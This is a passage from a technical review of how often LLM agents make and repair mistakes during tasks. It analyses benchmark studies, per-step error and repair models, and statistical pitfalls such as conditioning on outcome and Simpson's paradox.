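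The type of task matters too. A command that fails usually prints a message, so in coding both the error and its repair tend to leave traces that an annotator can point to. An unsupported claim about a historian's talks produces no message and can stay in the run to the end, and the answer may still be right. Coding runs would therefore probably have more visible repairs and research runs more unnoticed errors, even if the agents were equally careful in both.

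### The effect of run length

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If the chance of an error at each step is $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that a run of $n$ steps contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The table gives the result for three error rates.

| Steps in the run | 1% per step | 3% per step | 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
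| 20 | 18% | 46% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% | 87% |
| 80 | 55% | 91% | 98% |

An agent that makes an error on 3% of its steps would have at least one error in about a quarter of its 10-step runs and in nine out of ten of its 80-step runs. Studies of long tasks will therefore tend to report mistakes in most successful runs, while studies of short tasks will tend to report them in few.

Run length could account for a good part of the gap between Wang and colleagues' figure (36.9%) and Zhao and colleagues' (71%). The runs in TELBench average 12 spans, while Zhao and colleagues' successful runs average about 22 steps. If each span or step had a 3% chance of containing an error, 31% of 12-unit runs and 49% of 22-unit runs would contain at least one. That 18-point difference is about half of the gap. Spans and steps are not equivalent units, though, so the calculation shows only that length is too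 important to ignore.

In practice errors also cluster, so the formula should use the chance of an error after a correct step rather than the overall error rate. In Rahman and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, steps were wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. These rates imply that about 11% of all steps are wrong in the long run. With the 5.3% rate, the formula predicts an error in 66% of 20-step runs. With the 11% rate, it would predict an error in 91%.

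Mistakes also make runs longer, because repairing them takes steps. A run that would have taken 15 steps takes 20 if the agent needs five to correct a mistake. Hard tasks probably cause both longer runs and more mistakes. Finding more mistakes in longer successful runs would therefore not show that length caused them.

Real data don't always follow the pattern in the table either. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues published, the SWE-bench runs with a mistake had a median of 23 steps, and those without one had a median of 33.5. This may be because careful agents spend more steps reading and testing, or because some agents make a mistake, fail to notice it and finish early. Comparing agents on runs of similar length on the same tasks would be fairer than comparing a single percentage for each agent.

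### Older and newer models

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early scaffold for coding agents, already reported mistakes in successful runs. It counted failed edits, meaning unsuccessful attempts to change a file. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 286 tasks, and 113 of those runs had at least one failed edit. The paper gives this share as 31.5%, but 113 out of 286 is 39.5%, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong.

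The runs with failed edits had a median of two failed edits, and one had 26. Software can count failed edits without human judgement, which makes the measure easy to repeat. But the count misses other mistakes, such as an edit that is applied but changes the wrong function, so the share of successful runs with any mistake was probably higher.

Agents have improved a great deal since the runs that produced the 71% figure. The best of Zhao and colleagues' 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed 45% of its runs, while Xie and colleagues list a score of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which also has 89 tasks. It isn't clear how this improvement would change the share of successful runs that contain a mistake. A stronger model should make fewer errors on a given task, but it also completes harder tasks that older models failed, and those successes may include more repairs.

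Some counts exist for models from 2026, but they measure how many of the runs with an error succeeded. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on business spreadsheets and counts errors such as program crashes and wrong intermediate results. Claude Opus 4.6 ran into at least one error in 16% to 67% of tasks, depending on the type of task, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 62% to 88%. On tasks that involved financial models, Opus 4.6 still produced a fully correct result in 45% of the cases with an error, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 9%.

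Converting such figures into a share of successful runs also requires the pass rate of error-free runs. Suppose two agents each make an error in half of their runs and pass 45% of those. If the first agent passes 50% of its error-free runs and the second passes 90%, then 47% of the first agent's successes contain an error, compared with 33% of the second's. Both agents recover from errors equally often, but the second has more error-free successes, so runs with errors make up a smaller share of its total.

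*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports similar counts for newer models in tests where agents control robots by writing code. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48 of the 105 planning runs in which it had an execution error, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28. In one task, the agent has to excavate several sites and place a flag at the oldest. Opus 5.5's code failed in the first two rounds before the robot had done anything, but the model finished the task by round seven. The counts include only malformed code and calls that the robot's software rejected, so a wrong belief about which site was oldest would count only if it also caused such an error.

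## Repairs in failed runs, and whether repair explains success

Agents also repair many of their mistakes in runs that go on to fail. This complicates the common conclusion that the key difference between success and failure is whether the agent can recover. Zhao and colleagues, who found errors in 71% of successful runs, draw that conclusion, but testing it requires data on repair from both failed and successful runs.

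### Mistakes repaired before a failure

The 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated by hand came from two existing collections of agent failures, on tasks such as online shopping and research questions. They contained 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error, the earliest one whose correction would have let the run succeed. Qi and colleagues traced what became of the other 331 errors. Of these, the agents repaired 205 (61.9%), 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end, and 22 (6.6%) were dormant.

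Leaving out the critical errors raises the repair rate, because the agents were least likely to have repaired them. If the agents repaired none of them, the rate for all 381 errors is 54%. Qi and colleagues also counted each erroneous step separately, so a wrong belief that an agent stated in four steps could count four times. Their annotators often disagreed about whether an error had been repaired, so the result is only precise enough to say that agents repaired roughly half of the errors.

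In one run that Qi and colleagues analysed with their software, an agent repaired several errors but still failed because of one it didn't repair. A simulated airline customer wanted to change her flights and perhaps upgrade to business class, for no more than $200. The software found nine separate errors in the 49 steps and classed five as cleanly resolved. For example, the agent tried to pay with a certificate that had too little money on it, then moved on to another method. But at step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules require the same cabin for every flight in a reservation. The booking system charged the business price for both flights, and the payment failed. The agent took this for a payment problem, kept trying to pay, and finally handed the customer to a human.

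Rahman and colleagues report worse results. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues' strict definition of an error excludes many small slips that agents fix at once, and they don't count an agent as recovered if it repairs its first mistake but fails for another reason. Their recovery rate can't show whether repair leads to success, because recovery in their data means solving the task. They call the recovery finding "directional" because it rests on smaller samples than their main results.

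### Repair rates in ReInBench

ReInBench, Duan and colleagues' dataset, is a better source for repair rates because it includes both passed and failed runs, and each error is judged separately from the outcome. Its 1,259 runs contain 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725, or 52%.

In 986 of the runs, agents worked in browsers and desktop programs on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. In the other 273, an agent called SeeAct, running GPT-5, carried out tasks on websites. The repair rate was 54.8% on the OSWorld tasks and 32.8% on the website tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the average number of errors an agent left unrepaired.

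| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Repair rate | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 did, but it left slightly more unrepaired because it made more errors overall. Ranking the two models by repair rate therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by unrepaired errors.

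The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the model and the scaffold also differ. The web records also have no screenshots, so annotators, who needed evidence that a repair had worked, may have missed some web repairs.

Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. The slowest repairs took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. The medians cover only errors that agents repaired, so they don't show how long to wait before stepping in. An error still present after three steps might be fixed later or never.

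Agents controlling robots seem to take longer to correct mistakes. In *AgentRoboCritic*, GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly and stated the aim of each action, and a second copy of the model judged whether the action had achieved it. The agent corrected 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and 57.7% by the end of the run. These figures also combine successful and failed runs.

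### Whether one repair helps with the next

Duan and colleagues also looked at errors that followed a repaired one. They paired each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, but in only 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. When the types matched, the second repair also tended to be no slower than the first. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair.

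That may be true, but the same gap can appear without any learning. Suppose there are two equally common types of error, and an agent always repairs 90% of the easy type and 30% of the hard type. Among the errors it has repaired, 75% will then be easy. If the next error is of the same type, the chance of repair is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

and if it is of the other type, the chance is

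$$0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.45$$

These invented rates come close to the published ones, even though the agent in the example learns nothing. An error that the agent has repaired was probably easy to repair, so another of the same type will probably be easy too.

The pairing also gives some runs far more weight than others. A run with two errors can supply one pair, while a run in which an agent repairs ten errors in turn supplies 45. A better test of learning would compare how often agents repair a type of error the first time it appears in a run with how often they repair it the second time, whether or not they repaired the first one.

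### Repair and task completion

Among the 727 ReInBench runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. The average repair rate was 71.9% in successful runs and 37.8% in failed runs.

Repairing some errors was therefore no better than repairing none. One reason is that a single serious error can ruin a run, as it did for the airline customer. Partial repair also requires at least two errors, while many runs with no repairs probably had just one, so the runs with partial repair may have involved harder tasks.

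Repair was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Two-fifths of the runs in which agents repaired every error still failed, perhaps because the agent ran out of steps or couldn't do some other part of the task. A fifth of the runs without any repairs succeeded, presumably because their errors had no effect or weren't caught by the test. The comparison excludes runs with no errors, so it cannot show how much agents would gain by avoiding mistakes.

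### The claim that recovery matters more than avoiding errors

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim, stating that recovery ability, "not error avoidance", is the main difference between passed and failed tasks. Snorkel analysed 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 coding tasks and found about 4,000 errors. Passed tasks averaged 2.09 errors and failed tasks averaged 2.71. Agents repaired 95.0% of the errors in passed tasks and 73.5% of those in failed ones.

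Snorkel supplies datasets and test environments to AI developers, and its article ends by recommending more training on recovery and offering to help. A language model extracted all the labels. Snorkel gives no measure of their accuracy, and some look inconsistent. For Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the eight models, Snorkel reports that 42.0% of errors were fatal and that the model recovered from 70.2%. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the errors count as both fatal and recovered, unless the two figures refer to different sets of errors.

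Snorkel's errors also include failed network connections, which can happen without any mistake by the agent.

Snorkel argues that the ability to recover from errors separates success from failure, and that avoiding errors matters much less. Its premises are that passed and failed runs contain similar numbers of errors, and that agents repair a larger share of them in passed runs.

### Whether passed and failed runs have similar numbers of errors

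Snorkel's failed tasks had 30% more errors than its passed ones, so the two were only loosely "similar". Whether agents made errors at a higher rate in the failed tasks depends on how long the runs were. Zhao and colleagues' failed runs were nearly twice as long as their successful ones. If Snorkel's runs differed in length by as much, the failed ones had fewer errors per step.

Other studies find a wider gap between failed and successful runs. In the research runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the share of spans with errors was nearly three times as high in failed runs as in successful ones. That difference partly reflects repair, because their labels leave out most mistakes that an agent soon corrected.

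*AgentRoboCritic* is more useful here because it counts every failed action, including those the agent later corrected. About half of the successful runs (49.8%) contained at least one failed action. But the robots succeeded in 75.1% of runs with no failed actions and only 40.3% of runs with one or two.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in 58% of runs without an identifiable mistake and 30.5% of runs with one overall. The gap was large on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks but small on SWE-bench tasks. The published shares imply that agents solved about 50% of Terminal-Bench runs without a mistake and 19% of those with one, compared with about 76% and 72% on SWE-bench.

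This evidence suggests that avoiding errors matters, but it doesn't prove that mistakes caused the failures, since harder tasks probably lead to more of both.

### Why successful runs show more repair

The premise that agents repair a larger share of errors in passed runs than in failed ones has better support. The gap was 21.5 percentage points in Snorkel's data and 34 points in ReInBench. Zhao and colleagues found a related gap in how often agents responded to error signals. But such a gap would appear even if the agent's ability to repair errors were the same in every run.

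Suppose an agent makes two errors in every run. It repairs each with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and the run fails if either error goes unrepaired. The four combinations of repaired and unrepaired errors are then equally likely.

| What the agent repairs | Share of runs | Errors repaired | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 25% | 2 of 2 | Pass |
| Only the first error | 25% | 1 of 2 | Fail |
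| Only the second error | 25% | 1 of 2 | Fail |
| Neither error | 25% | 0 of 2 | Fail |

The passed runs have a repair rate of 100%. The three kinds of failed run contain six errors, and the agent repairs two of them, a rate of 33%. The agent is no better at repair in the runs it passes. The rates differ because sorting the runs by result puts every run where it happened to repair both errors in the passed group.

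Calculating a repair rate only from successful runs is an example of what statisticians call conditioning on the outcome. The rate will overestimate the agent's chance of repairing its next error, because a serious error that goes unrepaired makes the run fail and is therefore left out of the calculation.

For an agent that makes $n$ errors per run and repairs each with probability $r$, the repair rate in failed runs is

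$$\frac{r - r^n}{1 - r^n}$$

With $r = 0.9$, agents repair 47% of the errors in failed runs if each run has two errors, 76% if each has five and 85% if each has ten. Qi and colleagues found that agents repair most of their errors in the runs they fail. This can happen simply because an agent makes many errors in a run and misses one.

The example assumes that every unrepaired error is fatal, which is extreme. If an unrepaired error ruins the run only half the time, with everything else the same, the repair rate is 67% in successful runs and 29% in failed ones. The corresponding rates in ReInBench are 71.9% and 37.8%. A gap as large as the one Duan and colleagues found can therefore arise without any difference in ability, though this doesn't show that it did.

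Both of Snorkel's premises are true in the original example. Passed and failed runs have the same number of errors, and the agent repairs far more of them in the passed runs. Yet if the agent made one error per run instead of two, it would pass 50% of the time instead of 25%. To get the same gain through repair alone, it would have to raise its repair rate from 50% to about 71%. Similar error counts in passed and failed runs are therefore very weak evidence about the value of avoiding errors.

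Snorkel's own figures fit this explanation well. Multiplying the number of errors by the share repaired gives 1.99 repaired errors per task for both passed and failed tasks, but agents left 0.10 errors unrepaired per passed task and 0.72 per failed one. The averages don't show whether the extra errors in failed tasks are better described as a lack of recovery or as mistakes the agent should not have made.

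The evidence does support a weaker claim, that leaving a serious error unrepaired often ruins a run. In ReInBench, the completion rate was 60.0% when agents repaired everything and about 20% otherwise, as one would expect if this is true. But the claim doesn't imply that the agents that succeeded were better at repair than those that failed.

### Task difficulty

Task difficulty can produce the same pattern in another way. Suppose an agent makes one error in every run, and repairing it has no effect on whether the agent passes a given task. On easy tasks it repairs 90% of its errors and passes 80% of its runs, and on hard tasks it repairs 30% and passes 20%. With 100 runs of each kind, the repair rate is 78% in the passed runs and 42% in the failed ones, because most of the passed runs are on easy tasks, where the agent repairs more of its errors.

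Errors seem to vary greatly in how hard they are to repair. In Snorkel's data, agents recovered from every error caused by an unmet software dependency but from only 16% of failures to look up a network address. Errors were also concentrated in certain tasks. One security task, `heap-ctf`, produced 217 errors, or about 12 per run if Snorkel ran each task equally often.

Duan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence too. They trained a system to predict whether an agent would repair an error, using only the task and the five steps up to the error. On 238 test errors, it was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the model being tested. Always guessing that the agent would recover would have been right 56% to 67% of the time. Repair therefore depends partly on circumstances already visible when the error happens. These include both the agent's reasoning and the task's difficulty, so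 the result doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

This is also a reason to be cautious about correlations across benchmarks. Across the 12 robot benchmarks in *AgentRoboCritic*, the repair rate correlated at 0.81 with the success rate of runs that contained a failed action. Large, easily gripped objects in a benchmark would probably raise both rates. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) notes a similar match between two web agents, which recovered from 36% and 31% of their deviations from a human's route and completed 38% and 36% of their tasks. Two agents are too few to establish a relationship, and leaving a human's route isn't always a mistake.

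In Rahman and colleagues' data, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to success within either benchmark. On SWE-bench, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they noticed their first mistake. On Terminal-Bench, they solved it 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Pooling the two benchmarks misleadingly makes noticing look harmful, with success rates of very roughly 23% for agents that noticed and 45% for those that didn't. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because agents noticed most of their mistakes on Terminal-Bench, where few runs recovered, and missed most of them on SWE-bench, where many did.

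Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to feedback. On SWE-bench, a failing test can expose an error the agent missed, and a passing test can confirm the fix. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, including how hard they are for the agents even when no mistake is made.

### Comparisons that hold up better

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, show how much controlling for difficulty can change a result. They collected 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They first compared each agent's successful runs with its failed ones, but the failures tend to be on harder tasks. They then compared successful and failed runs on the same task, though the successes tend to come from better agents.

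Earlier studies had linked longer runs to failure, but when Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for task difficulty, longer runs were linked to success. They could make this comparison only on the 416 of 500 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Success was more consistently linked to gathering context before editing and putting more effort into checking the work.

Comparing repair in passed and failed runs is unsafe even when one agent runs many times on one task. Repeated runs hold ability and difficulty constant, but the runs are still sorted by outcome. The example with two errors per run already involves a single agent of fixed ability and could involve a single task, yet the repair rate is still 100% in passed runs and 33% in failed runs.

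A safer method is to calculate each agent's repair rate over all its runs, passed and failed, and compare agents on the same tasks. In the example this gives the correct rate of 50%. Duan and colleagues did this for the tasks on which all three desktop models made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. The 20.6-point gap between the two Claude models is almost the same as on the full set of tasks, so a difference in tasks is unlikely to explain it. Kimi's rate was eight points lower than on the full set, which suggests that some of its high overall rate came from errors on easier tasks.

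The models also often succeeded at repair on different tasks. Duan and colleagues found that, among the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three models did so on 7.8% and exactly one did on 52.9%. These percentages are consistent with a pool of as few as 51 tasks, and each model normally had one run per task, so much of the variation could be chance.

If its labels are sound, Snorkel's comparison of models is also more informative than its comparison of passed and failed tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 made 2.09 errors per task and repaired 87.0% of them, leaving 0.27 unrepaired. Qwen 3 Coder made 3.04 and repaired 83.5%, leaving 0.50. Slightly more than half of that difference comes from Qwen's additional errors, and the rest from its lower repair rate. Nemotron 3 Nano made about as many errors as Qwen but left 0.89 unrepaired, so its lower repair rate accounts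 for the whole difference between those two. Avoiding errors and repairing them both matter, but how much each matters depends on which models are compared.

Even when agents attempt the same tasks, each faces only its own errors. A strong agent may avoid the simple slips that are easiest to fix, so its remaining errors are unusually hard and its repair rate understates its ability. Restarting different agents from the same saved mistake would also remove that difference.

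## Per-step error models with and without repair

A per-step error model estimates an agent's chance of finishing a task from its chance of making a mistake at each step. The simplest version leaves out repair, so it greatly underestimates the success rate of agents that fix about half of their mistakes. Adding repair requires one more number, the chance that the agent fixes a mistake, and published counts of successful runs with and without mistakes give a rough estimate of it.

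### The model without repair

Suppose a task takes $N$ steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability $q$, and any wrong step ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$S = (1-q)^N$$

An agent that is wrong on 1% of its steps has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step one. Over 100 steps, raising the error rate from 1% to 2% lowers the chance of success from 37% to 13%, and raising it to 3% lowers the chance to 5%.

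People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used it in 2023 to argue that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around to find the longest task that an agent completes with a given probability $s$:

$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The run length that gives a 50% chance of success is roughly $0.69/q$ steps, where $q$ is the per-step error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to about 690, though the gain looks tiny on a short test.

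Both arguments assume that the task takes a set number of steps and that each step carries the same risk of error. They also assume that only an error can make the run fail, that no error is harmless, and that the agent never repairs one. Sinha and colleagues state that they assume constant, independent accuracy and no self-correction. They describe the result as illustrative and add that their measure of task accuracy also ignores self-correction. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a formal version of the same result, with the condition that the final answer is correct if and only if all $N$ steps are correct.

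That condition does not hold for real agents. Rahman and colleagues found that some runs succeed despite a mistake, and others fail without one that annotators can identify.

Errors tend to cluster after the first one, so they aren't independent. This doesn't invalidate the formula if any error is fatal, because nothing after the first error can change the result. The formula uses only the chance of an error in a run that has had none so far.

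### Adding immediate repair

Now suppose the agent repairs each error with probability $r$, immediately and at no cost, and that an unrepaired error is still fatal. At each step the agent makes no error with probability $1-q$, makes and repairs one with probability $qr$, and ruins the run with probability $q(1-r)$. Its chance of success is therefore

$$S = \bigl(1 - q(1-r)\bigr)^N$$

The quantity $q(1-r)$ is the hazard, which is the chance that a run that is still viable becomes doomed at the next step.

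The same model gives the share of successful runs that are clean. The chance of a run with no errors is $(1-q)^N$, as before, and all such runs succeed. Dividing by $S$ gives

$$c = \left(\frac{1-q}{1-q(1-r)}\right)^N$$

The table shows the results for an agent that makes an error on 5% of its steps.

| Repair probability | Hazard | Success over 40 steps | Success over 80 steps | Clean share of 40-step successes |
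|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 36% | 13% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 67% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 90% | 82% | 14% |

Repair raises success a great deal, but success still decays exponentially with the number of steps. In every row, success over 80 steps is the square of success over 40. If the hazard is constant and above zero, the agent will eventually fail on a long enough task, though that may take thousands of steps.

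The error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired affect success only through their product, so halving either has the same effect. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors would gain as much from repairing 95% as from making half as many errors.

The clean share falls as repair improves, because better repair lets more runs with errors succeed. A low clean share could therefore come from an agent that makes many errors or from one that is very good at repairing them. The clean share also falls as tasks get longer.

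### Estimating the two rates from published counts

You can calculate $q$ and $r$ from the success rate and the clean share. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 610 of 1,794 runs succeeded, so $S = 0.34$, and 29% of the successes had no observed error, so $c = 0.29$. You can set $N = 27$, the median number of steps in their failed runs.

Clean successes made up $0.34 \times 0.29$, or about 9.9%, of all runs. In the model this equals $(1-q)^{27}$, so

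$$1 - q = 0.099^{1/27} \approx 0.918$$

$$1 - q(1-r) = 0.34^{1/27} \approx 0.961$$

The error rate is then about 8.2% per step and the hazard about 3.9%, which makes $r$ about 0.52, meaning that agents survived just over half of their errors.

With the same error rate but no repair, the model would predict about 10% success instead of 34%. The 10% is the share of all runs that were clean successes, so it is not independent evidence for the model, but it does show how far off the simple formula would be for these agents.

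The choice of 27 steps is questionable because failed runs are a poor guide to how many steps a task needs. However, this choice has little effect on $r$.

| Steps assumed | Basis | Error rate per step | Hazard | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Estimated mean of successful runs | 10.0% | 4.8% | 0.52 |
| 27 | Median of failed runs | 8.2% | 3.9% | 0.52 |
| 35 | Mean of all runs | 6.4% | 3.0% | 0.53 |
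| 42 | Mean of failed runs | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.53 |

A longer assumed run lowers the error rate and the hazard by nearly the same factor, so their ratio barely moves. When $q$ is small, $N$ cancels out and

$$r \approx \frac{\ln c}{\ln S + \ln c}$$

which gives 0.53 here.

This calculation is only illustrative because it treats 89 very different tasks as one. Suppose the agents always fail half of the tasks. Their success rate on the other half is then 68%, and the same calculation gives an $r$ of about 0.76. The tasks they always fail lower the overall success rate without affecting the clean share, so pooling all the tasks makes repair look less likely than it is. If repair is equally likely on every task, mixing easy and hard tasks always lowers the estimate. If agents also repair errors more easily on easy tasks, the bias could go either way.

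Harmless errors have the opposite effect. In this model, $r$ is the chance that an error doesn't ruin the run, either because the agent repaired it or because nothing depended on it. In the data of Duan and colleagues, agents still succeeded in about a fifth of the runs in which they made errors and repaired none of them. If a fifth of all errors were harmless, agents would need to repair only 40% of the rest to produce an $r$ of 0.52. The repair rate in Duan and colleagues' dataset is also 52%, but the match is a coincidence, because their figure comes from other tasks, leaves out harmless errors that nobody fixed, and includes errors made after a run was already lost.

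The estimates of $q$ and $r$ also depend on what annotators count as an error. Suppose they labeled the same runs under a narrower definition, which left out slips that agents fix at once, and found 70% of the successes clean, about the share that Rahman and colleagues found under their own narrower definition. The error rate $q$ would drop from 8.2% to 5.2% and $r$ from 0.52 to 0.24. The hazard would still be 3.9%, since it depends only on the success rate and the number of steps.

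### Repairs that do damage

An agent that checks its work can also "correct" something that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, includes this in a per-step model. He splits the repair probability into a catch rate, the chance of noticing an error, and a fix rate, the chance of fixing an error once noticed. He then adds the chance $f$ of a false alarm on a correct step and the chance $d$ that the resulting correction breaks it. The chance that a step ends up right is

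$$(1-q)(1-fd) + qr$$

where $r$ is the catch rate times the fix rate. Checking helps only if $qr$ is greater than $(1-q)fd$.

This condition gets harder to meet as agents improve. With an error rate of 8% and a repair probability of 0.5, checking reduces total errors as long as it damages fewer than about 4% of correct steps. With an error rate of 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

Dastidar works for Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, and he measured these rates on the company's own product. A small checking model reviewed 397 finished spreadsheets, of which 40 were wrong. It flagged 8 of the 40, and the system fixed 6 of those, so the combined repair probability was 0.15. The checking model raised no false alarms on the 357 correct spreadsheets, though its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

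The system's main weakness was noticing errors. Catching the 32 it missed could have raised the score by up to 8 percentage points, while fixing the two it caught but failed to repair would have added half a point. In a single trial where the model that edited the spreadsheets also checked them, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. These rates apply to whole tasks, so using 0.15 in a formula for individual steps would be a mistake.

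### When repair takes time

Assuming immediate repair simplifies a model but is unrealistic. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, successful recoveries took a median of five steps. Failure was often gradual too. The decisive error in failed runs came at a median of step 7, but half of those runs were still recoverable until around step 12. After 61% of decisive errors, the agent had at least one more step in which it could apparently have recovered, and after 44% it had three or more.

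*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that allows for this delay. At each step, a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error but can still succeed) or failed. The table gives the probabilities of moving between these states at each step.

| Current state | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1-q$ | $q$ | 0 |
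| Contaminated | $r$ | $1-r-b$ | $b$ |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here $r$ is the chance of repair at each step, rather than the chance that the agent ever repairs the error, and $b$ is the chance that contamination turns into failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues used illustrative values that were not fitted to data, setting $q$ at 0.03 and $b$ at 0.05. With no repair, about 10% of runs are still viable after 100 steps, and with $r$ at 0.25 about 60% are.

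Take $r = 0.2$ as an example. A contaminated run leaves that state with probability 0.25 per step, so contamination lasts four steps on average. Repair is four times as likely as failure, which means that the agent eventually repairs $r/(r+b)$, or 80%, of its errors. The long-run hazard should therefore be close to the error rate times the share of errors that end in failure:

$$\frac{qb}{r+b} = 0.03 \times 0.2 = 0.006$$

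The exact value is

$$h = \frac{(q+r+b) - \sqrt{(q+r+b)^2 - 4qb}}{2} \approx 0.0055$$

It is slightly lower because, in this model, a contaminated run cannot pick up a new error until the agent repairs the old one.

The hazard takes a few steps to reach this level. A run starts clean and has to become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard is zero at the first step, 0.15% at the second and about 0.5% by the tenth. After that, survival decays almost exponentially, as it did with immediate repair.

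If contamination is brief compared with the run, the long-run hazard depends much more on the share of errors that the agent eventually repairs than on how quickly it repairs them. If both $r$ and $b$ double, so that contamination lasts two steps instead of four, the hazard rises only from 0.0055 to 0.0057.

Repair speed matters more when the run is about to end. In the example, about 11% of viable runs are contaminated at any given time. After 100 steps, 59% of runs are viable but only 53% are clean, so the success rate is 53% if the tests would catch the remaining errors.

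A model with a constant chance of repair probably overstates that chance for runs that have been stuck for a while. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite figures from *SWE-agent*, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but that share fell to 57.2% after a failed attempt. Some of that drop must occur because difficult edits are more likely to fail at first. Whatever the cause, an agent that has already failed to repair an error is less likely than average to repair it next time, and the model doesn't account for this.

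### When some steps matter more than others

All of these models treat steps as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drop that assumption. They write about tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. They argue that only a small share of tokens, around 5% to 10%, depends on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. Their two-rate model is

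$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the others have a much lower error rate, $e_{\text{non}}$.

In an agent run, the key tokens would correspond to key steps, such as choosing a plan or deciding what caused a bug. Suppose a 100-step run has 10 key steps with a 5% error rate and 90 ordinary steps with a 0.1% error rate. Its chance of success is 55%. If every step instead had the average error rate of 0.59%, the chance would also be 55%. So for a run of a given length, unequal error rates alone barely change the chance of success.

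The difference comes from how the number of key steps grows with the task. The table extends the same example to longer tasks.

| Steps | Key steps grow in proportion | Key steps grow with the square root | Key steps stay at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 400 | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| 1,600 | Under 0.01% | 3% | 12% |

If the number of key steps grows in proportion to task length, success still decays exponentially. The decay is slower if the number grows more slowly than length. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that reliability could stop falling once a task has no more key decisions to make, but this also requires the ordinary steps to become almost free of risk. In the last column, the ordinary steps remain risky enough that success keeps falling. If they carried no risk, success would stay at 60%.

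Some evidence suggests that agent steps differ in this way. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes by type. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of the first mistakes in a run but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of the total. Many faulty actions resulted from an earlier wrong belief or plan. This fits the idea that a few decisions account for much of the risk, but it doesn't show how the number of such decisions grows with task length.

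Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their decay curves are theoretical rather than fitted to data. They also leave the link between tokens and agent steps to later work. Their formula has no separate term for repair, although multiplying each error rate by the share of errors the agent fails to repair would add one.

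### What a per-step accuracy measures

Per-step accuracy is the share of steps that are correct. Subtracting it from one can give a very poor estimate of the hazard, as the three-state example shows. With $q = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$ and $r = 0.2$, three different rates describe the same agent. The last column shows the prediction each rate would give for a 100-step task if used as a constant hazard.

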